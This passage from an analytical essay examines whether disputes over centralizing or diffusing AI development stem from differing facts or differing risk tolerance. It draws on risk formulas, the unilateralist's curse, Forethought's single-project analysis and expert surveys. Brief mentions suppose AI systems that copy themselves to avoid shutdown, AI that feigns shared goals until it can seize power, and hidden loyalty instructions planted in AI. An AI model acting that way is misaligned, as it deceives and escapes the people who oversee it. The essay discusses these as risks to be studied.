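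He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who would make decisions for them underestimated how much they valued the time. Others who choose on someone else's behalf could make the same mistake, including those who assume that the old have little to lose.

What people want may also differ from their narrow interests. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, and a young man might prefer an earlier one for the sake of his parents. In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom agreed that people have preferences that a count of life years leaves out, such as wanting the world not to end.

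Jones finds a similar division by income. In his first model, the highest annual risk worth taking is the growth rate divided by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If γ is 2, that value is 7c − 1, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the American average of $40,000. With AI growth of 10% a year, the limits are

| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life | Highest acceptable annual risk |
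|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 4.0% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 13 | 0.8% |

The formula fails for the very poor. It puts the value of a year of life at zero for someone who consumes about $5,700 a year and below zero for anyone poorer, though few of them would agree that they would be better off dead. The table also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the gains went to shareholders in rich countries, poor people would run the risk for a much smaller gain.

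Most people who build AI are not poor, but they may have their own reasons to take risks. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones suggests that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person.

A selfish developer can also accept more risk without being any less cautious. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end all other threats to survival, and safety research steadily reduces the danger of launching it. Someone who only wants to maximize the chance of survival should launch when the danger falls to

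b / (b + s)

where b is the yearly risk from other threats and s is the yearly rate at which research reduces the danger. If s is 10% and other threats have a 0.1% chance per year of destroying humanity, the best time to launch for humanity's sake is when the danger reaches about 1%. A developer who cares only about personal survival and has a 1% chance of dying each year would launch at about 9%.

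Competition can produce the same behavior. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, points out that standard investment theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up. He models them as rivals, each trying to move first. A government in such a race might accept a risk it would refuse without a rival, so its conduct is poor evidence of its attitude to risk.

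### The unilateralist's curse

Diffusion gives many actors the power to impose a risk on everyone else. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many risky actions even if every actor wants only the common good, because some will misjudge whether an action would help or harm. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) gives the example of five people who could each release a technology. If four decide it is too dangerous, the fifth can still release it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

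Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of misjudging a release, and their mistakes are independent. The outcome depends on how many must agree before the release goes ahead.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

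The rule in the last row has the same flaw as giving everyone a veto, because one mistaken objector can deprive everyone else of a benefit. If the developers relied on the same tests and so made the same mistakes, the three rules would give more similar results.

The same thing can happen when nobody is mistaken. If all five developers correctly put the risk of a release at 2%, and four would accept at most 1% but the fifth would accept 3%, the fifth goes ahead. Better forecasts would not prevent this, because the developers disagree only about how much risk to take. Adding developers can raise the highest risk tolerance in the group but cannot lower it.

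If a government chose one of the five at random to control the technology, the chance of a release would fall from 100% to 20%. But governments don't choose controllers at random, and a process that rewards ambition might pick the boldest. The other four would then be unable to act on their own judgment, even if the controller were making a terrible mistake.

A central controller may also fear tyranny less than everyone else does. An official who expected to be in power might value tyranny at 100 instead of Ruth's 60. Centralization would then be worth 90.0 points to the official instead of 86.4, almost as much as the 90.2 that Ruth gives to diffusion. Centralization thus replaces the problem of the least cautious developer with that of a controller whose interests differ from the public's.

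Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone in these situations. Critics doubt that it would have served people well in the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that the three themselves concede that the historical record does not clearly support it. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* suggests that people's habit of going along with a group may already produce about the right amount of restraint, in which case adding a deliberate rule could make them too timid. For AI, the case for conformity is strongest when a release would be hard to reverse, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

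### Voting, citizens' panels, liability and insurance

A vote replaces the risk attitude of one controller, or of the boldest developer, with the majority's. If everyone shared the forecast and Ruth's outcome values, and differed only in the exponent of their risk function, centralization would win when more than half of voters had an exponent above about 2.02. But voting gives everyone equal weight, however much they stand to lose. If 60 voters each gain one point from a policy and 40 each lose ten, the policy passes and the group is 340 points worse off.

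A citizens' panel, a group of randomly chosen people who study an issue before making a recommendation, could meet Buchak's requirement that a small group mirror the larger one. Its members could hear evidence for weeks, which few voters have time to do. But the split of opinion on a panel of 100 could easily differ from the public's by ten percentage points, and a national panel would still leave out foreigners and future generations. A government might also influence the panel's recommendation by choosing the experts who brief it.

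Votes and panels cannot restrain a developer unless someone has the power to stop it. A country that wants to act on the public's attitude to risk therefore needs some control over who may release the most dangerous models, even if it otherwise favors sharing AI widely.

Liability leaves the decision with developers but makes them pay for the harm they cause. A company that had to pay in full would have a reason to weigh other people's losses as heavily as its own. But no company can pay for the largest disasters. Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion in damage, and the developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the developer can expect to pay no more than $1 billion, so it would still go ahead if it expected $10 billion in profit.

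A government could also require developers to buy insurance before a release. Insurers, with their own money at stake, could charge less for safer models, so developers would pay part of the expected cost of a disaster in advance. This might work well for a disaster that cost $50 billion, but no insurer could cover one that cost $50 trillion, let alone the end of civilization. Insurance would also do little about tyranny, because a ruler who controlled the courts would not have to pay.

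## How can one tell a disagreement about risk tolerance from one about facts?

Two people can give the same estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe and still disagree about the facts. Suppose Mei and Paul advise a government, and both put the chance at 10% under present policy. Mei thinks centralization would cut it to 2%. Paul thinks it would cut it only to 9%, because foreign developers would carry on as before. Both think a catastrophe would be 90 points worse than the ordinary good future, and that centralization would do 3 points of harm through forgone benefits and added danger of tyranny. If Mei is right, centralization prevents 0.08 × 90 = 7.2 points of expected loss, which is more than the 3 points of harm, so she should support it. If Paul is right, it prevents only 0.9 points, so he should oppose it. Someone who knew only their 10% estimates and their opposite conclusions might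 wrongly infer that Paul was more willing to take risks.

People can also give different risk estimates but agree on how much centralization would help. If one person expects it to lower the risk from 50% to 49% and another expects it to lower the risk from 2% to 1%, both expect a reduction of one percentage point, so they may want the same policy.

A headline estimate usually includes a guess about politics too. Someone who puts the risk at 2% under centralization and 18% under diffusion, and thinks each policy equally likely, will report 10%. If an election makes centralization more likely, the estimate will fall, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

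### A procedure for finding the source

Two people who want different policies can find out why in five steps:

1. Agree on a list of outcomes and a period of time, then separately write down the probability of each outcome under each policy.
2. Separately value the outcomes, using gambles like those that defined the baseline values, and say how much extra weight the worst outcomes should get.
3. Work out each person's break-even point, the probability at which their preferred policy would change.
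4. Exchange forecasts, so that each person combines their own values with the other's probabilities.
5. See whose preferred policy changes.

They should value the outcomes before anyone calculates a result. Otherwise they may adjust the values until the answer is the one they wanted.

The break-even point could be a ratio, like the exchange rate between catastrophe and tyranny, or a limit on a single probability. Ruth, for example, would choose diffusion until its chance of catastrophe reached 9.2%, if the chance of tyranny under centralization stayed at 9%. For someone who shares her other values but gives the exceptional future 95 points instead of 100, the limit is 6.4%, and at 90 points it is 3.7%.

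The table compares Ruth, who estimates the risk at 5%, with four people who favor centralization.

| Person | Estimated risk | Break-even point | Ruth's choice with this person's estimate | This person's choice with Ruth's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 12% | 6.4% | Centralization | Diffusion |
| Omar | 5% | 3.7% | Diffusion | Centralization |
| Ivan | 12% | 3.7% | Centralization | Centralization |
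| Leila | 8% | 6.4% | Diffusion | Diffusion |

Ruth and Nadia disagree about the facts. Their values differ slightly, but each would switch sides if she believed the other's forecast. Ruth and Omar would keep their positions even if they adopted each other's forecasts, so their disagreement is about values.

In the other two cases, only one person would switch sides after accepting the other's estimate. Ruth would join Ivan if he persuaded her that the risk was 12%, but he would still want centralization if she persuaded him that it was 5%. Leila would join Ruth if she came to believe the risk was 5%, but Ruth would not join Leila at 8%.

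Two people who come to accept the same estimate will still disagree only if it falls between their break-even points. Ruth and Nadia would both choose diffusion if they agreed the risk was 5%, and centralization if they agreed it was 12%. But if new research convinced them both that the risk was 8%, Ruth would choose diffusion and Nadia centralization, and their disagreement about facts would have become one about values.

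### When caution changes the estimate

The procedure gives the wrong answer if people have already built caution into their probabilities. Suppose Omar's best estimate is 5%, but he says 10% to be on the safe side. An official who shares Ruth's values and believes him will choose centralization, although his best estimate favors diffusion. If the official is also cautious and squares the probabilities, as Buchak's rule permits, caution about catastrophe counts twice. The table shows centralization's lead in points.

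| Official's decision rule | Omar reports 5% | Omar reports 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −3.8 | +0.7 |
| Squared probabilities | −0.1 | +8.2 |

The packages come out nearly equal when either kind of caution is applied alone, but applying both puts centralization far ahead. Perhaps neither Omar nor the official intended that result.

Caution can also push an estimate down. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on attitudes among AI researchers, borrows an example about a toll bridge from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A cautious accountant plans for half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer plans for ten times the expected traffic. Both plans are sensible, but neither figure is a forecast. An AI researcher who predicts modest effects in order to sound careful is using the accountant's kind of caution, although safety requires the engineer's.

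One way to check whether the harm an event would cause has distorted someone's estimate of its probability is to ask about the same event with different consequences. A laboratory manager might estimate the chance that a freezer fails this year at 1% when it holds harmless bacteria and 5% when it holds a deadly virus. Unless the freezers or their maintenance differ, the manager has let the harm affect the estimate.

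Hopes may also affect forecasts. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to rate possible developments in AI. Experts who considered the developments more beneficial also tended to think them more likely, with a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.14 among the public. Wishful thinking could explain this pattern, but it could also be that the experts who know most about AI's progress have good reasons to expect both more change and more benefit.

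Some stated probabilities may not be real estimates. *Four mindset disagreements* cites a 2022 survey in which 48% of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI's long-term effects would be extremely bad. The essay describes the field as strangely calm for people who believe this. A reader replied that many researchers give survey answers that don't match any stable belief they hold. If so, a researcher who answers 10% and keeps working in the field has not necessarily accepted a 10% risk.

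### Should there be just one Western AGI project?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is a good test of the procedure because it breaks the case for centralization into parts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Davidson and Hadshar compare a single project, closely tied to the US government, with several competing ones. This is a narrower choice than Ruth and Omar's, because even several large companies would be far more centralized than a world of open weights.

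They are very unsure whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their tentative best guess is that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. The table sorts the main issues.

| Issue | Questions of fact | Questions of value |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Would a single project slow the race, or would China speed up in response? | How much delay is a safer system worth? |
| Security of model weights | Would stronger protection outweigh more determined attacks? | Is theft by a rival state worse than theft by terrorists? |
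| Concentrated power | How much more likely would a coup become? | How bad would a dictatorship be, and is sharing power good in itself? |

Merging the Western projects would end the race between them, but that race may do less harm than it seems, because regulation could slow it and companies sometimes compete on safety, for example by looking for flaws in one another's systems. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause before building superintelligence. But bureaucracy might slow the project, and China might merge its own projects. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

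A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Forethought therefore expects centralizing to do more to keep model weights from minor groups than from China, which has the resources to respond with a more serious attack.

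The argument about power mixes facts and values. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and it could more easily hide instructions in its AI to be loyal to particular people. Lawmakers could require the project to let other companies sell access to its models but could later repeal that requirement, whereas a company with competitors has to sell access to survive. These are predictions about how likely an abuse of power is. Davidson and Hadshar also consider it unfair for a few people to shape the future, and a reader could accept all the predictions without sharing that judgment.

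Most of their online critics dispute the facts. One argues that each additional project is another chance to build a disastrous AI, the same reasoning as in the formula for separate actors. Another thinks several projects would be only as secure as the weakest one. A third expects centralization to slow progress greatly and points to fusion research, which the critic says stalled after funding went to a single approach. Others reply that fusion had to wait for better magnets and materials. Critics also point out that concentrated power is a danger only if people stay in control of the AI, so the conclusion depends on AI takeover being fairly unlikely.

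Some criticisms mix values with facts, or question the comparison itself. One reader doubts that pluralism is good in general, since nobody wants many groups to own weapons of mass destruction. That disagreement is partly about values and partly about how much AI resembles a weapon. Another reader would compare centralized and widely shared AI at the same level of capability rather than at the same date, because a single project might have more capable AI at that date. Neither new evidence nor different values would settle this objection, because the two sides first have to agree on what they are comparing.

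Davidson and Hadshar state the main value judgment openly when they ask whether to prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. They give no probabilities, so suppose that centralizing raises the chance of beating China from 60% to 70% and the chance of an American dictatorship from 2% to 5%. If nothing else changes, centralizing is better when

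0.10 × L(China wins) > 0.03 × L(dictatorship)

where L is how bad each result would be. Someone should therefore support the merger only if they think an American dictatorship would be less than about 3.3 times as bad as China winning. If the merger had no effect on the race with China, which is close to Forethought's best guess, nobody who dislikes dictatorship could support it on these grounds.

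This dispute looks more like Ruth's with Nadia than Ruth's with Omar, because exchanging forecasts would probably change many minds. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that centralizing would do much to prevent an AI takeover, and they think several projects could be secure enough. A critic who believed both claims would lose the main reasons for wanting a merger. Davidson and Hadshar are so unsure of their verdict that they would probably reverse it if they became convinced that a merger would greatly reduce the risk of takeover.

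### Do experts disagree about facts or values?

The strongest evidence that facts matter more comes from *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast interviews. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into premises and conclusions. On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. They then identified the root disagreements in each pair, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. On average, 40% of these were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

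The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are a typical pair. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good systems defending people against bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody could recover from a serious failure.

The models seem to have interpreted the interviews fairly reliably, since two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of 200 chains of reasoning. Speakers often leave their values unstated, and Koçak and colleagues had the models fill them in. But the method could easily miss differences in risk tolerance. Two guests who both call extinction unacceptable do not contradict each other, even if one would accept a 5% chance of it in return for great benefits and the other would accept only 0.1%. The guests were also mostly debating how dangerous AI is, rather than choosing a policy.

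The share of disagreements that are about values also depends on the topic. In debates about AI companions it was about a third, though the sample was small. The clinical question of whether loneliness falls matters less in those debates than whether friendship with a machine counts as real friendship.

Experts can also disagree about facts for a long time without persuading each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. By the end, they could summarize one another's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

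The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group thought about what had happened to other species when humans arrived.

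The groups in this stalemate gave different probabilities for the same event, which is a disagreement about facts even if nobody can settle it soon. It does not show that they had different values. The disagreement shrank when they were asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The worried group gave a median of 40% and the skeptics 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute did not measure how much risk either group would accept.

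In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on a policy question, namely when people should build AGI. Those who wanted it soon tended to see AI as a tool that people can control. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI was 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI. This suggests that beliefs about control influence what experts want, but experts may also adopt beliefs that suit what they already want. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and Field did not ask what chance of disaster participants would tolerate.

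Some people do say that their values set them apart. In one online discussion, a reader told a participant that his estimates of existential risk were close to the median in their community. The participant replied that his values differed sharply from other members'. He would accept a noticeable increase in risk for faster progress, and did not think humans had to stay in control of the future. But even his disagreement was only partly about values, because he also disagreed with them about facts, such as whether an AI would pretend to share human goals until it could seize power.

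*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) likewise defends faster development mainly by citing its benefits to people alive today, such as better medicine and greater prosperity. Someone could share Barnett's forecast of those benefits and still oppose faster development because they give more weight to future generations.

### What do surveys of AI risk measure?

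*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, first if governments and companies added no new safeguards and then if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. After each round, the experts saw the others' anonymous answers and could revise their own.

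| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |

The experts gave estimates under two policies, as the procedure requires, but those policies were not centralization and diffusion. The description of "practical" safeguards was also so brief that experts may have imagined very different ones. An expert thinking of strict licensing and another thinking of better security tests could give the same number for different reasons.

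The definition of catastrophe also contained a value judgment. It covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm such as the global collapse of democracy. At $10 million per life, the figure Jones used, a million deaths would be as bad as losing $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that lasting authoritarian rule might belong with disasters that kill 100 million people. So one cannot tell from the estimates whether the experts fear concentrated power more or less than other dangers.

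The experts differed most over how likely the worst outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many existing safety rules, but this is their own comparison with other industries. They did not ask the experts how much risk they would tolerate.

Surveys that compare experts with the public raise a similar problem. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate how likely each of 18 possible harms was and, separately, how large its impact would be. Voters gave higher ratings than experts on both, and were more likely to want AI development slowed or paused.

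The voters could want a slower pace because they expect more harm, because they would accept less of it, or both. The impact ratings don't distinguish between these reasons, because a voter who gives a terrorist attack a high rating may expect more deaths than an expert does or may care more about the same number. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could learn more by comparing voters and experts who gave the same ratings. If those voters still wanted a slower pace than the experts, a difference in values would be more likely.

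Brauner and colleagues come closest to measuring how people weigh risks against benefits. They had each participant rate 15 of 71 possible developments for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, then estimated how strongly the risk and benefit ratings predicted the overall rating. Benefits had 3.19 times as much influence as risks among the experts, and 1.95 times as much among the public. The two groups therefore seem to differ in more than their forecasts, since the public saw greater risks than the experts did and also gave risk more weight relative to benefit.

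Even so, these ratios do not show how much risk people would accept. A person who rates a risk as "high" might mean that it is likely, severe or both, and someone who gives an overall rating of "positive" is not committed to any policy. Most of the developments were also far less serious than the end of civilization. Someone might give benefits three times as much weight as risks when judging AI in offices, yet refuse even a 1% chance of extinction.

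### What would a decisive study ask?

A study that measured risk tolerance directly would give all participants the same probabilities. Researchers could first ask participants to forecast the outcomes of centralization and diffusion, say how much they value each outcome, and choose between the two approaches. They would then ask everyone to choose again, assuming the forecast they were given was correct.

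Suppose 400 of 1,000 participants first choose centralization and 600 choose diffusion, which makes 400 × 600 = 240,000 pairs of people who disagree. When given the same forecast, 100 of the 400 still choose centralization and 540 of the 600 still choose diffusion, so 100 × 540 = 54,000 of the original pairs, or 22.5%, still disagree in the same way. Differences in forecasts cannot explain those disagreements, so they must come from values, risk attitudes or a bias toward one of the policies.

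Researchers should vary the probabilities at random, because two people given the same forecast would choose differently only if it fell between their break-even points. If a participant chose diffusion when the chance of catastrophe was 3% and centralization when it was 6%, their break-even point would lie between those figures. Varying the benefits as well would show whether a low break-even point came from fear of catastrophe or from doubt that faster progress was worth much. A single number like Aaronson's Faust parameter doesn't distinguish between the two.

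Some participants would not believe the numbers. A person who thinks the true risk is 20% may keep choosing on that basis even when told to assume 5%. Researchers could ask participants to explain their choices, then check the explanations for arguments that contradict the assumed forecast. They could also describe the same choice with an invented name in place of "AI", since people are less likely to have firm beliefs about an unfamiliar technology.

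To find out whether caution affects people's own forecasts, the researchers could tell half the participants that a particular AI system failure would be harmless and the other half that it would be deadly, then ask both groups how likely the failure is. They should also repeat the questions a few weeks later. If someone would accept a 2% chance of catastrophe in March and a 20% chance in April, neither answer would be a good basis for policy.
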